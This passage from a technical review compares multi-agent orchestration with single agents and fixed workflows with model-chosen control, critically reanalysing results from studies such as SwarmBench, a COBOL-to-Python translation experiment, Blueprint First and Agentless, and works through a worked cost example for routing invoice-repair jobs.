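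Part of the loss comes from the matched budget, because four agents sharing one agent's tokens get about a quarter each and spend some of those on messages. The messages also omit details. For example, a subagent might report that the billing module adds tax once, without mentioning that the module assumes prices before tax. A single agent that had read the module would still have that detail in its context.

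Kim and colleagues found that coordination reduced performance more on tasks with many tools, and that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. Moonshot's swarm outperformed single agents that scored well above that threshold. The two results are compatible because Moonshot trained its orchestrator to delegate and let its swarm do more total work.

The regression explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data it wasn't fitted to. It is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting its score, and it picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. That figure would be easier to judge if compared with the success rate of a simple rule, such as always picking the arrangement that wins most often.

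### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In the same study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before combining the agents' results, whereas independent agents' mistakes can reach the final answer unchecked.

They describe these as trace-level factors, meaning that they concern errors in the record of a run. They aren't multiples of the final failure rate, which could rise 17.2-fold only if the single agent failed fewer than 6% of tasks. A factor above 1 doesn't rule out a better result either, since centralised agents made the largest gain in the study. The factors are more useful for comparing the two designs, and they show that errors were amplified about a quarter as much with central coordination as with independent agents.

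### How well current models orchestrate

An orchestrator that checks its subagents must also combine their work well, which is what models do worst. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, such as finding the cause of a fault from system logs or writing a survey of several papers. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, so it had to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool of smaller ones.

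GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, and did best on six of the eight kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. A language model that graded the process rated the orchestrators lower on combining results than on dividing the task or delegating the parts. Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

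Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten both overall and on the wide-search problems, which use the same dataset as WideSearch. Its trained skill at delegation may depend on the subagents and tools it had in Moonshot's harness. If so, teams that adopt a trained orchestrator should test it with their own executors before relying on it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model for which Gao and colleagues report scores both as an orchestrator and working alone. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, although it did better alone at downloading files (40.1 against 34.3) and at finding the causes of faults (3.2 against 2.0). As an orchestrator it could also call on the other models in the pool, so the gain doesn't come from delegation alone. GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, but there is no score for it working alone, so the results don't show whether it would have done better without a team.

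### Why central checking and lost messages give different answers

The benefit of central coordination seems to conflict with the results of a study on faulty messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests and deliberately lost, delayed or damaged a message in most of them. In runs with a fault, a structure they call flat succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential structure and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

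The names "sequential", "flat" and "hierarchical" are misleading. In the sequential structure, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that decides. The flat structure has the same chain plus a direct link that carries an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical structure, a supervisor gives the task to one worker and gets the evidence back. None of the three has an orchestrator that compares the work of several subagents. The experiment tests how much a second route for the evidence helps, so it can't show whether agents do better without a supervisor.

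The choice of faults also favoured the flat structure. Five of the six kinds in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, where the flat structure has a spare link. When the handover failed completely, the flat structure's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. When the fault affected the earlier request to the worker or the result of a tool call, the difference was less than 0.7 points.

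An agent can also recover lost information by fetching it again. On tasks in a website's administration pages, the sequential and hierarchical structures succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool result, because the worker was still browsing and could get another. They always failed after losing the final evidence, because no further tool calls followed.

An orchestrator can check only the messages that reach it. Central coordination therefore helps when a subagent reports something false and the orchestrator has evidence against it, but not when the report never arrives. It also adds a risk, because an orchestrator's mistake reaches every subagent, as when CaptainAgent's manager gave its team the wrong question. Errors can also persist after being noticed. In 41% of the failed Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues studied, some agent or check flagged a deviation, but the error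 remained.

The two findings suggest giving the orchestrator a second way to get the evidence. Each subagent on the invoice repair could save its test output to a shared folder as well as reporting to the orchestrator. If a report doesn't arrive, the harness can detect that and read the folder.

Incomplete messages need a further check. Of the failures in which part of a message was missing, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of trouble. On software repairs, the flat structure succeeded in at least 79% of runs when the handover was lost entirely but in none when it arrived incomplete, even though the structure had a spare link. The scoring partly explains this, since a run could fail for lacking the required evidence even if its answer was right. Still, a few lines of code can reject a report that lacks its required fields, without an orchestrator's judgement.

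### Which parts of a task to hand over

Delegation suits a task when its parts are independent, each part takes much longer than writing the instructions and reading the report, and someone can check and combine the results. The case for it is stronger when the material won't fit in one context or the user needs an answer quickly. If each decision changes what the next should be, one agent that remembers everything is usually the better choice.

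The invoice repair contains both kinds of work. Suppose thirty of its sixty actions search six modules and the other thirty locate, fix and test the fault in order. Six subagents could each search one module in five actions. The run would take 30 + 1 + 5 = 36 critical steps instead of 60, and adding more subagents could not bring it below 30. Dividing the edits would be riskier, because one subagent might remove tax from the discount routine while another changes refunds on the assumption that the tax is still there.

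A fair test of delegation needs a single agent with the same advantages. The comparisons above differ in what they hold equal:

| Comparison | Models | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5*, swarm against one agent | Same model | Equal limit on critical steps, not on total work |
| Kim and colleagues, four arrangements against one agent | Same range of models | Matched |
| Gao and colleagues, Haiku as orchestrator against Haiku alone | Orchestrator can call other models | Not matched |
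| Xu and colleagues, three bidders against one agent | Three sets of weights against one | Matched in training |

The test should give both systems the same model, total tokens, tools, training and access to the source material. The single agent should be able to clear or summarise its context, since that removed most of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp. It should also be able to spend its budget on several attempts and use the same checker to choose among them, because repeated ordinary runs can match a more elaborate system, as Oota and colleagues found on software repairs. A second test could match elapsed time instead of total tokens, for users who would pay for more computation to get an answer sooner.

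## Fixed and model-chosen control compared on the same tasks

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) meets most of these conditions but tests a different choice, whether code or the model should decide the order of steps. In the experiment, models translated programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still depend on. Lwin and Kumar kept the models, prompts, tools and source programs the same and changed only what controlled the order of steps.

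### Translating COBOL programs

The 382 programs come from a standard COBOL test suite, which also supplies tests with known results. In the fixed version, code applies the model's translation, validates it and runs the tests in the same order every time, with a limited number of retries. In the other version, the model decides which tool to use next, how to respond to a failure and when to stop. The table gives the results as percentages.

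| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Full success | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model-chosen | 96.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model-chosen | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 96.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
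| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model-chosen | 95.8 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 |

Accuracy is the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. A run is a full success if the translation passes every test without a runtime error. Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times with different random seeds, and the last two columns show how accurate the unlucky runs were. The 5th percentile is the accuracy that only one run in twenty falls below, and the worst tenth is the average accuracy of the lowest-scoring 10% of runs.

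Fixed control has the higher accuracy and model-chosen control has more full successes. Both can be true because accuracy gives credit for partly correct translations. If S is the rate of full success and F is the average accuracy of the other runs, then

mean accuracy = S + (1 − S)·F.

For Sonnet 4.5, this gives an F of about 65% under fixed control and 56% under model-chosen control, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 66% and 43%. Model-chosen control therefore led to fewer failures, but worse ones. A company that discards any translation with a failing test should prefer model-chosen control, while one whose programmers finish the incomplete translations might prefer fixed control.

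Lwin and Kumar also conclude that fixed control reduces variation between runs, but their evidence is weak. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst tenth is 1.3 points below the mean under both kinds of control. Only Grok shows a noticeable difference, with its worst tenth 1.8 points below the mean under fixed control and 2.4 points below under model-chosen control.

The worst-tenth figure implies that most of Sonnet's failures under fixed control recur on the same programs, like the tasks in METR's suite that GPT-5 always failed. About a tenth of its runs fell short, averaging 65% accuracy. If those failures had been spread randomly across programs, the worst-tenth figure would have been near 91% even with three runs per program, but it was 95.3%.

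Lwin and Kumar give neither error bars nor the number of runs per program, so it is unclear whether the differences in accuracy or success exceed noise. The three gaps in full success are 1.6, 2.7 and 3.4 points. With one run per program, each would have a standard error of about two points, and repeated runs would reduce it. Every difference has the same direction in all three models, but on any one measure this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The detailed test counts don't help because they contain errors. In the numeric module, for example, the fixed-control translations are reported as passing 4,390 tests, but the original programs have only 4,369.

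The difference in token use is much too large to be noise. On the more complex groups of programs, the model in control used roughly 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the fixed pipeline used 400,000 to 700,000. Lwin and Kumar put the largest reduction at a factor of 3.5. The difference also complicates the comparison of success rates, since the model may have finished more programs by doing more work. A fixed pipeline with a higher limit on retries would have been a useful third condition.

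### How much the blueprint knew

In the COBOL study, both versions had the same information. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for fixed control, but its workflow also contained expert knowledge that the other systems lacked. An expert writes the procedure as a program, called a blueprint, which calls the model only for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. The paper compares this system on TravelPlanner with a ReAct agent and with ATLAS, a Google system in which separate agents search, manage constraints, plan and check. All three used Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the percentage of plans that met each standard.

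| System | Every commonsense rule | Every explicit requirement | Both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.5 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| ATLAS | 31.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | – |
| Blueprint | 54.4 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 10.2 |

Qiu and colleagues also emphasise their counts of commonsense violations (11 for the blueprint, 275 for ATLAS) and steps (10.2 for the blueprint, 14.0 for ReAct). The 11 can't be right as described, because 45.6% of the blueprint's plans broke at least one commonsense rule, which would be about 456 of the stated 1,000 plans. The percentages fit 180 tasks, the size of the benchmark's validation set, but even then 82 plans must contain a violation. On the traveller's explicit requirements, the blueprint had more violations than ATLAS (336 against 265).

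The blueprint checks the same eight commonsense rules and five explicit requirements as the benchmark's scoring program. For example, it removes restaurants already in the itinerary from the options before the model chooses. The user's request doesn't state the commonsense rules, so in the main comparison the other systems had to guess them.

To address this objection, Qiu and colleagues added all thirteen rules to the other systems' prompts on 100 tasks. ReAct then scored 17.0 and ATLAS 24.5, compared with 37.2 for the blueprint. They define this score as the average share of constraints satisfied, but by that definition ATLAS would already have scored about 64 in the main experiment, so the numbers look more like rates of complete success. If they are, telling ATLAS the rules closed a little over a quarter of its gap with the blueprint.

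As with the linter rule, the remaining gap may come from enforcing rules in code rather than from fixing the order of steps. None of the other systems had code that rejected an itinerary with a repeated restaurant, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The blueprint's advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint succeeded on 40% of tasks and ATLAS on 35%. The blueprint's success rate was 2.3 times that of ATLAS on three-day trips and 3.2 times on seven-day trips, so Qiu and colleagues say its advantage grows with trip length. In percentage points, however, its lead shrank from 30 to 17.

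The blueprint's lead was smaller on other benchmarks. On ALFWorld, it completed 130 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 122, but the blueprint took more steps (16.8 against 14.0). On ScienceWorld, it solved 17 of 30 tasks in an average of 16.6 steps, while ReAct solved 13 in 22.3. Both failed on several kinds of ScienceWorld task, such as growing plants, that require discoveries that can't be written into a fixed procedure in advance. Qiu and colleagues report a three-seed average of 70.4% for the blueprint on ScienceWorld, with a spread of only 1.9 points, which is hard to reconcile with 17 out of 30.

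They also describe two blueprints in production, each of which calls a model twice per incident and drafts a ticket for a person to review. One diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. It cut the time to a reviewed draft from about 30 minutes to five. It also blocks copying a server's memory while the server is handling users' requests, because copying pauses the server. Copies made while a server was in use fell from about six a quarter to none. The other blueprint sorts crashes in an Android app, where the share of false alarms among tickets fell from 30% to 8%. The earlier times come from manual work, so these results show the blueprints were useful but not that an agent with the same safeguards would have done worse.

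In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe another task that suits a fixed order. Customs codes are hierarchical, so their workflow finds the four-digit heading before the six-digit subheading. It chose the right six-digit code for 64.2% of products. The best agent they cite scored 46.8% on the same benchmark, but it had to give all ten digits, so the two scores aren't comparable.

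### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They wrote fixed workflows for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning, then gave the same tools to a ReAct agent. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1. The fixed workflows averaged a score of 0.64 and a cost of $0.70 per hundred examples, while ReAct averaged 0.56 and $1.66.

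ReAct was not cheaper on any task, but it scored higher on seven. One was the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent responds to a customer whose next message it can't predict. ReAct scored 0.56 and the fixed workflow scored 0.52. Just over half of the fixed workflows' average lead came from two tasks, one on financial reports and the other on tax rules.

The researchers tuned the workflows by hand over about six weeks, while ReAct had a default prompt generated from the task description. Kumar and colleagues say this setup leaves out exactly the information in the hand-written workflow. The comparison's results therefore measure the combined value of a fixed order and an expert's advice on how to do the task.

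Better tools could matter as much as the choice of control. For three sets of reasoning puzzles, the researchers had a language model design the tools from records of earlier runs. Each tool was a model call for one kind of reasoning step. With those tools, ReAct averaged 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the hand-written workflows with hand-written tools, but it cost about ten times as much.

A coding model also wrote workflows. On eight tasks, its best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-written ones. Some of the model's programs never called a language model because they solved the benchmark by ordinary search. That is fine if real jobs resemble the benchmark, but a program that extracts facts by matching patterns may fail when a customer words a request differently.

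### Agentless and the history of a benchmark

The idea that a fixed pipeline could compete with agents on software repair became prominent in 2024. The fixed pipeline in *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) first narrows the search from files to functions to lines, then has GPT-4o write 40 patches. It selects one using the project's existing tests, a generated test that reproduces the fault, and a vote among the remaining patches.

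On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, Agentless fixed 32.0% at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, a well-known agent at the time, fixed 18% to 23% at $1.62 to $2.53, depending on the model. Agentless had the best result among open-source systems, four issues ahead of AutoCodeRover-v2, which fixed 30.7% with the same model. Eight closed systems did better, and the best of them fixed 43.0%. OpenAI then adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

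Xia and colleagues argued that the models of 2024 were easily confused when they had many actions to choose from and couldn't recognise their own mistakes. Those limits have since eased. Anthropic's engineer, for instance, dropped the rule of building one feature at a time when a newer model no longer needed it. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence that a fixed pipeline would still match an agent built on a current model.

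The benchmark has also become less credible. Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite contained the exact patch, 10.0% lacked information needed for a fix, and 5.0% suggested a misleading fix. The later findings of weak tests and leaked solutions in the parent benchmark make it even harder to tell whether a rising score comes from better control, a better model or familiarity with the answers.

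### Where the model's choices help

A fixed workflow can't recover from an omission that no later step looks for. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) describes a workflow that reads a scientific paper, lists the datasets it mentions, and then asks for the details of each one. If the first list misses a dataset, the result will be incomplete even if every later step works correctly.

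Adding a fixed step for every possible problem is wasteful. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), adding a second search to a question-answering workflow raised its score only from 0.163 to 0.170 and nearly doubled its running time. Adding a verification step made the results worse. Some questions benefited from more evidence, but others could be answered after the first search, so it was more useful to decide whether to search again for each question.

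*ControlScope* (2026) tested whether a model should be allowed to revise a workflow. The original workflows solved 13 of 20 tasks. The revised workflows solved 15 or 16 when the reviewing model reasoned before answering, but only 10 to 13 with a faster reviewer. In the best result, the revised workflows solved four tasks that the originals had failed and failed one that the originals had solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the results do not support letting a weak model rewrite a workflow that already works.

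One industrial team also moved from fixed towards model-chosen control, for practical reasons. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that reads research papers and proposes improvements to a recommender system. Its engineers had fixed the order of reading, checking and repair, but new kinds of paper kept requiring another branch in the code. They therefore let the agent choose what to read and how to revise its proposal, but kept permissions, budgets and output checks under the code's control. The agent then sometimes kept reading without committing to a proposal, or reopened the whole investigation after a small comment. To prevent this, the team made it submit a complete proposal first and then address only the problem that prevented approval. They report no measured comparison of the two versions.

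### Learning which workflow to use

A system can also choose among several fixed workflows. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model write workflows for a sample of training questions, revises the workflows that fail, and keeps the successful ones. It then trains a selector to match each question to a workflow.

The selector is a contextual bandit, which is reinforcement learning with a horizon of one. It sees a question q, picks a workflow w and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the answer. Since there is only one decision, there is no problem of credit assignment. During training, it picks the workflow with the highest value of

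f(x) + α·√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where x is a list of numbers that represents the question and the workflow's code, f predicts the reward, and A records which combinations the selector has tried. The second term is large for unfamiliar combinations, so the selector tries workflows whose value it doesn't yet know. The constant α sets how strongly it explores. After training, it uses the prediction f alone.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 81.4% on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for AFlow, which searches for one workflow per benchmark. A better estimate of what choosing adds comes from comparing the selector with a simpler bandit that had the same pool of workflows but settled on a single one for all questions. The bandit scored 1.6 points lower on average across one mathematics and one coding benchmark. The selector's gain is modest, but the models that chose their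 own planning modes did no better than chance. Sun and colleagues' selector learned from up to 1,200 scored attempts, whereas those models mostly had to judge from the task description.

The selector chooses a workflow before the run starts and can't switch if that workflow goes wrong. Its results therefore show that reward training can improve the use of fixed workflows, but not whether a trained agent would do better or worse than a fixed workflow.

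### Routing a thousand jobs

To see when choosing between a workflow and an agent is worthwhile, suppose the invoice company has 1,000 repair jobs, 900 of them of a known kind. A fixed workflow solves 95% of the known jobs and none of the others, and costs 1 unit per job. An agent solves 92% of all jobs and costs 3.5 units per job.

A perfect router would send the 900 known jobs to the workflow and the other 100 to the agent. Now suppose the router wrongly sends a fraction a of the known jobs to the agent and a fraction b of the unfamiliar ones to the workflow. The expected totals are

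solved = 947 − 27a − 92b  and  cost = 1,250 + 2,250a − 250b.

| Arrangement | Jobs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow for every job | 855 | 1,000 |
| Agent for every job | 920 | 3,500 |
| Perfect routing | 947 | 1,250 |
| 10% of known jobs go to the agent | 944 | 1,475 |
| 20% of unfamiliar jobs go to the workflow | 929 | 1,200 |
| Both errors | 926 | 1,425 |
| A random tenth of all jobs go to the agent | 862 | 1,250 |

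Random routing costs as much as perfect routing but solves only about seven more jobs than the workflow alone, so nearly all the benefit of routing depends on recognising unfamiliar jobs. If the router misses more than 29% of those jobs, it solves fewer jobs overall than the agent alone, but still at about a third of the cost.

Sending a known job to the agent wastes 2.5 units and hardly changes the chance of success, but sending an unfamiliar job to the workflow guarantees failure. If a solved job is worth 20 units, the router should use the agent whenever a job has more than about a 16% chance of being unfamiliar.

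Running the workflow first and passing its failures to the agent may work better than routing. If a check catches all 145 failures, sending them to the agent adds about 508 to the cost, for a total of about 1,508. The agent would solve 92 of the 100 unfamiliar jobs and perhaps some of the 45 known jobs that the workflow failed, bringing the number of solved jobs to between 947 and 988. But if the check misses half the failures, at most 922 jobs are solved. This approach also depends on failed attempts doing no damage, so it suits software patches better than refunds.

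### Trained policies against fixed workflows

These experiments compare fixed workflows mainly with agents that had no reward training on the task. The closest available comparison with reward-trained agents combines results from separate studies. On TravelPlanner, Wu and colleagues' reward-trained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on up to 62.8% of tasks, while Qiu and colleagues' blueprint succeeded on 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both systems made use of the benchmark's rules, which were built into the trained model's reward and the blueprint's code. On ALFWorld, HiPER's trained model and the blueprint both succeeded on about 97% of tasks. But the studies used different models and harnesses, and the trained models had practised on similar tasks.

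A proper test would compare a fixed workflow and an agent loop built on the same base model, each with and without reward training. The workflow needs a trained version because training can also improve the model calls within its steps. All four systems should have the same tools, rule checks and token limit, and the two trained versions should have the same training budget. The test should include kinds of tasks that neither the workflow's design nor the training covered, and each system should attempt every task several times.

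For the invoice company, such a test would show whether a trained agent still skips the final test run often enough to justify hard-coding that step. It would also show whether training on ordinary tax bugs helps the agent recognise a bug report that is wrong because the law has changed, or makes it more likely to patch a correct program.
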